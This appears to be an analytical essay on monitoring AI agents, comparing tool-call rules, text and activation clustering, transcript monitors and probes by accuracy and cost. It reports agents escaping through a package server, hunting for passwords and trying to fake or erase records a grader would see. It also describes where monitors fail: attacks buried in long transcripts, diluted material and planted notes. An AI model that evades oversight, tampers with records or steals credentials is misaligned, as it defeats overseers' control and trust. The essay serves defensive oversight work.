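When the agent with the failing test stops editing code and starts searching for passwords, its commands change too. A program that reads those commands might detect the switch without access to the model. Activation clustering is therefore worth using only if it detects changes earlier than a transcript reader or a probe would, takes less compute, or catches changes that they miss.

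### Rules on tool calls

Rules are fast because they can check a command before it runs. A ban on opening other users' folders would stop the agent at its first attempt, whereas the CUSUM in the earlier example needs about nine steps. The check takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it blocked the command. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

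Rules fail when nobody has written one for the case at hand, or when an agent misuses a route it needs for its work. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents first got out through the server that supplied software packages. An activation monitor might detect an agent using a permitted tool in an unfamiliar way, but so might a program that looks for unfamiliar commands.

### Clustering the text of actions

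*Divergent Paths* shows how much information such a program could use. The researchers ran three models 50 times on each of many tasks in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They used a separate embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, to convert each action and each result into a vector. They joined the two vectors for each step and grouped the steps with HDBSCAN, so each run became a sequence of cluster numbers. They then trained a simple classifier on about 33 labelled runs of a task to predict whether other runs of that task would succeed.

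The table shows the range of AUROC across the three models, using the best version of each method. The second column of scores comes from averaging the vectors for all the steps without clustering them. The last column comes from a network trained on many tasks to separate successful runs from failed ones.

| Type of task | Clusters | Average of all steps | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.87–0.92 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 |
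| Function calling | 0.86–0.95 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.69–0.79 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.78–0.87 |

The clusters beat the plain average in only four of the nine combinations of task and model, which fits the earlier evidence that clustering adds little to a simpler distance. A classifier that ignored the order of the clusters usually did about as well as one that used the order. That is mildly encouraging for a CUSUM based on cluster shares, which also ignores order.

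The researchers also tried including the agent's written reasoning, which only one of the three models exposed. The AUROC with clusters fell from 0.916 to 0.852, while the AUROC without clusters hardly changed. Including reasoning may also make an activation monitor less accurate, so an overseer could try clustering the reasoning tokens separately from the commands.

An agent can succeed at its task by doing something it isn't permitted to do, such as using a stolen password. The researchers also built new clusters for each task from up to 50 runs of it, and few overseers have that many runs of the same job. The trained network worked fairly well on models it wasn't trained on, but on an unfamiliar benchmark it did no better than an untrained network.

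Even so, an overseer should probably try text clustering before activation clustering. Text clustering works on closed models. Updating the agent's model also doesn't change the embedding model, so the same command still produces the same vector. When the commands and files change with the task, as they do between coding and server administration, activations may add little.

### What transcript monitors miss

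A transcript monitor can read the user's instructions and judge whether a step was allowed, which neither kind of clustering can do. Its main weakness is handling long transcripts. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

In 2026, researchers tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors on longer transcripts, with prompts adjusted so that each flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. In one test, an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before the attack, the monitors missed it 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcript. Attacks in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to detect. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of attacks. Opus 4.6 did much better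 when it could reason at length.

The researchers then inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with obvious attacks, such as a command that sends the user's data to an outside address, but not with the firewall attacks when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Running the monitor at several points during the job also helped, because it could then read an action soon after it happened. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

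Activation clustering would catch only some of what these monitors missed. Disabling a firewall is system administration, so the activations might move to another cluster. But the researchers planted the obvious attacks by adding one malicious command to an ordinary tool call, and averaging the activations over a step could easily hide the effect of a single command.

A simpler remedy is to divide the transcript into short pieces and have the monitor read each one separately. This takes hardly any more tokens than reading the whole transcript once, but the monitor may not connect a password in one piece with a login in another.

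Activations have a clearer advantage when the transcript is unreliable. Henry reports METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked for ways to fake, alter or erase records of their work that they expected a grader to see. Editing a transcript doesn't change activations the overseer has already recorded, although an agent with enough access might tamper with those too. Activations may also matter more as models write out less of their reasoning, a trend AISI has measured. But Henry quotes a December 2025 warning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

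### The agent's own activations or a second reading

Activations might contain information about the agent that the text doesn't. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026). In one, an agent used a tool to fetch a proposed code change and had to accept or reject it. The tool's output included a planted note claiming a human reviewer had already approved the change. Among the runs where the agent accepted the change, the monitor had to identify those where the agent would have rejected it without the note. In the other task, the model judged whether a forum poster was in the wrong, and the planted text hinted at the user's opinion.

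Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that read the model's stored computations after it had answered. Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original run and three on altered versions, which the same model processed from scratch. One version paraphrased the prompt, another put the exact words of the conversation into a single message, and the third kept both the words and the layout but added a notice that this was a replay. All four monitors had to predict the model's behaviour in the original run, and the table gives their AUROC.

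| Task and model | Paraphrase | Single message | Replay notice | Original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Code review, Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Forum posts, Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Forum posts, Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Forum posts, Gemma 4 12B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Forum posts, Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

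The monitor that used activations from the original run was always the best of the four, but its lead over the next best was at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B on the forum posts, that lead could have been chance. The lead was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed whether the hint had made a difference. In another test, on Qwen3-14B, original activations also helped a monitor predict, before the model had seen a hint, whether the hint would sway it.

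A much cruder measurement, based only on how strongly the model favored its answer over the alternative, scored a surprisingly high 0.92 to 0.96 on the forum posts. On the code reviews it scored only 0.56 for Qwen, but 0.82 for Gemma, slightly above the monitor trained on the original run.

These results weaken the claim that an agent's live activations reveal much that the text doesn't. When the same model reread the same words, its activations were nearly as informative as the live ones. Oldfield and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which activation-based methods did no better than text-only ones, and Sinha's word-based detectors did about as well as the activation probe.

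The experiments don't show whether clustering adds anything. All the monitors were trained on thousands of labelled examples, each answer was a single token, and the models wrote no reasoning. The same model also did the rereading, so a customer of a closed model can't assume that a different model's activations would work equally well.

### Probes that name what they find

A clustering alarm tells the overseer only that the work looks different. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor that can also give the reason. They defined 23 elements of behaviour, such as making a threat, building trust and discussing payment tools, and trained a classifier to recognise each from a model's activations, using 300 short examples per element. An overseer can combine the elements into rules. The rule for phishing, for example, is

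$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click or enter} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". "Click or enter" and "provide" are instructions that the model gives to a person.

On Mistral-7B, the rules detected nine kinds of misuse with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each, and they flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects. Classifiers trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 7% of these harmless conversations on average, and 35% of the ones related to phishing. The rules flagged 0.8% of everyday conversations in one collection and 8.8% in another, so the low rates in the main test may not carry over to ordinary use.

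GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL when the violations were plain in the text. When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted the harmful material with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for one kind of misuse and 15% for another, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% of every kind. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current monitor would probably do better. GAVEL's advantage here comes from checking five-token segments, and averaging activations over a whole step loses that advantage.

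An agent's overseer could define "searching for credentials" and "deploying software" as elements, then write a rule that raises an alarm when the first appears without the second. That would separate some permitted uses of a password from forbidden ones, which clusters can't reliably do. But Rozenfeld and colleagues tested conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges and usually let a rule combine elements from anywhere in the conversation. In a long job, combining elements this way would cause many false alarms. Suppose a rule requires two elements, and the classifier wrongly detects each in 0.1% of steps. Over 1,000 steps, both errors would occur in about 40% of jobs. Requiring both elements to appear within the same block of ten steps would reduce that to about 1%.

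Probes also need less computation than a transcript monitor. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes on Llama 3.3 70B that used much less computation than language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and performed about as well on unfamiliar data. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that prompting a model is a reasonable approach when computation is plentiful, but that probes can do better with enough training data. Their probes also improved when they added a question about the property being detected to the text before reading the activations, especially when there were few training examples. A clustering monitor could similarly add a question about what kind of work the agent is doing and cluster the activations that follow.

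When an overseer can name a change and collect examples of it, a probe is probably the better choice. Clustering is useful for changes nobody has thought of, though it will detect them less reliably than a probe detects the changes it was trained on.

### Computation, storage and access

Consider a job of 1,000 steps and 500,000 tokens, or 500 tokens per step. A transcript monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes 500,000 tokens. If it rereads everything so far after each step, the total is

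$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1000) \approx 250 \text{ million tokens}$$

Reusing earlier computation would reduce this a great deal, and so would checking less often.

| Monitor | Extra work for the job |
|---|---|
| Rules | Checks up to 1,000 tool calls |
| Text clustering | Runs up to 500,000 tokens through an embedding model |
| Transcript monitor, one reading | Runs 500,000 tokens through a language model |
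| Transcript monitor, full rereading after every step | Runs about 250 million tokens through a language model |
| Probe or activation clustering | Does a little arithmetic on activations the agent's model has already computed |

Clustering takes little arithmetic. Reducing a vector from 2,880 numbers to 100 takes 288,000 multiplications, and measuring its Mahalanobis distance to 12 clusters takes roughly another 120,000. A model that uses 3 billion weights per token does billions of multiplications to produce each one. Recording the reference set, rebuilding the clusters after each update and investigating alarms take more work than the clustering arithmetic.

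Reading transcripts thoroughly can be very expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on API credits investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. Routine monitoring would cost far less per transcript, but a large developer has many more transcripts to monitor.

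Storage depends on how much detail the overseer keeps. One layer's activations are 2,880 numbers of two bytes each, which take 5,760 bytes per token, or 2.88 GB for the whole job. Keeping only one average per step takes 5.76 MB. For 100,000 such jobs, the full activations take 288 TB and the averages take 576 GB.

The averages are enough to run the alarms, but an overseer can't use them to recover the activations for single sentences. Storing the text as well solves most of this problem, because the overseer can replay it through the same model and recompute the detailed activations for suspicious stretches. The text takes only about 2 MB per job if each token needs four bytes. Oldfield and colleagues got nearly identical results from live computations and from replaying the exact tokens through the same model. Replaying the text works only while the old version of the model is still available.

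Customers who reach a closed model only through an API can't record its activations, which leaves them with rules, text clustering and transcript monitors.

### Choosing what to read

Activation clustering fits best at the start of a chain of monitors, where it can pick out the parts of a long job that a person or a more compute-intensive monitor should read. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, which begins with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Clustering could run alongside the probes and flag parts of the job that none of them was trained to recognise.

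False alarms are much less of a problem if the amount of reading is fixed in advance. Suppose the overseer divides the 1,000 steps into 50 stretches of 20 and sends the five most unfamiliar to a transcript monitor, along with the user's instructions and access rules. The monitor then reads a tenth of the job however many stretches look strange. If one stretch contains a password search, five stretches chosen at random would include it 10% of the time. If the clustering score separates such stretches from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.8, and the scores for both kinds are Gaussian with equal spread, the five most unfamiliar stretches would include it about 46% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.9, they would include it about 70% of the time.

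Reading less may also help the transcript monitor. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors often did better with part of an agent's record than with all of it. Let $c$ be the chance that clustering selects the bad stretch, $m_s$ the chance that the monitor recognises it in a short extract, and $m_l$ the chance that it does so in the full transcript. Selecting stretches catches more when

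$$c \, m_s > m_l$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $m_s = 0.95$, the overseer would catch about 67% of the searches. That is an improvement only if the monitor would miss more than a third of them when reading the full transcript. Reading all 50 stretches separately would catch 95% but require ten times as much reading, so an overseer with the resources to do that should do it instead.

Text clustering could rank the stretches too, and it would be sensible to run it alongside activation clustering. Activations would add most where they look unusual but the text looks ordinary. The overseer should also review some stretches chosen at random to find out what both rankings miss.
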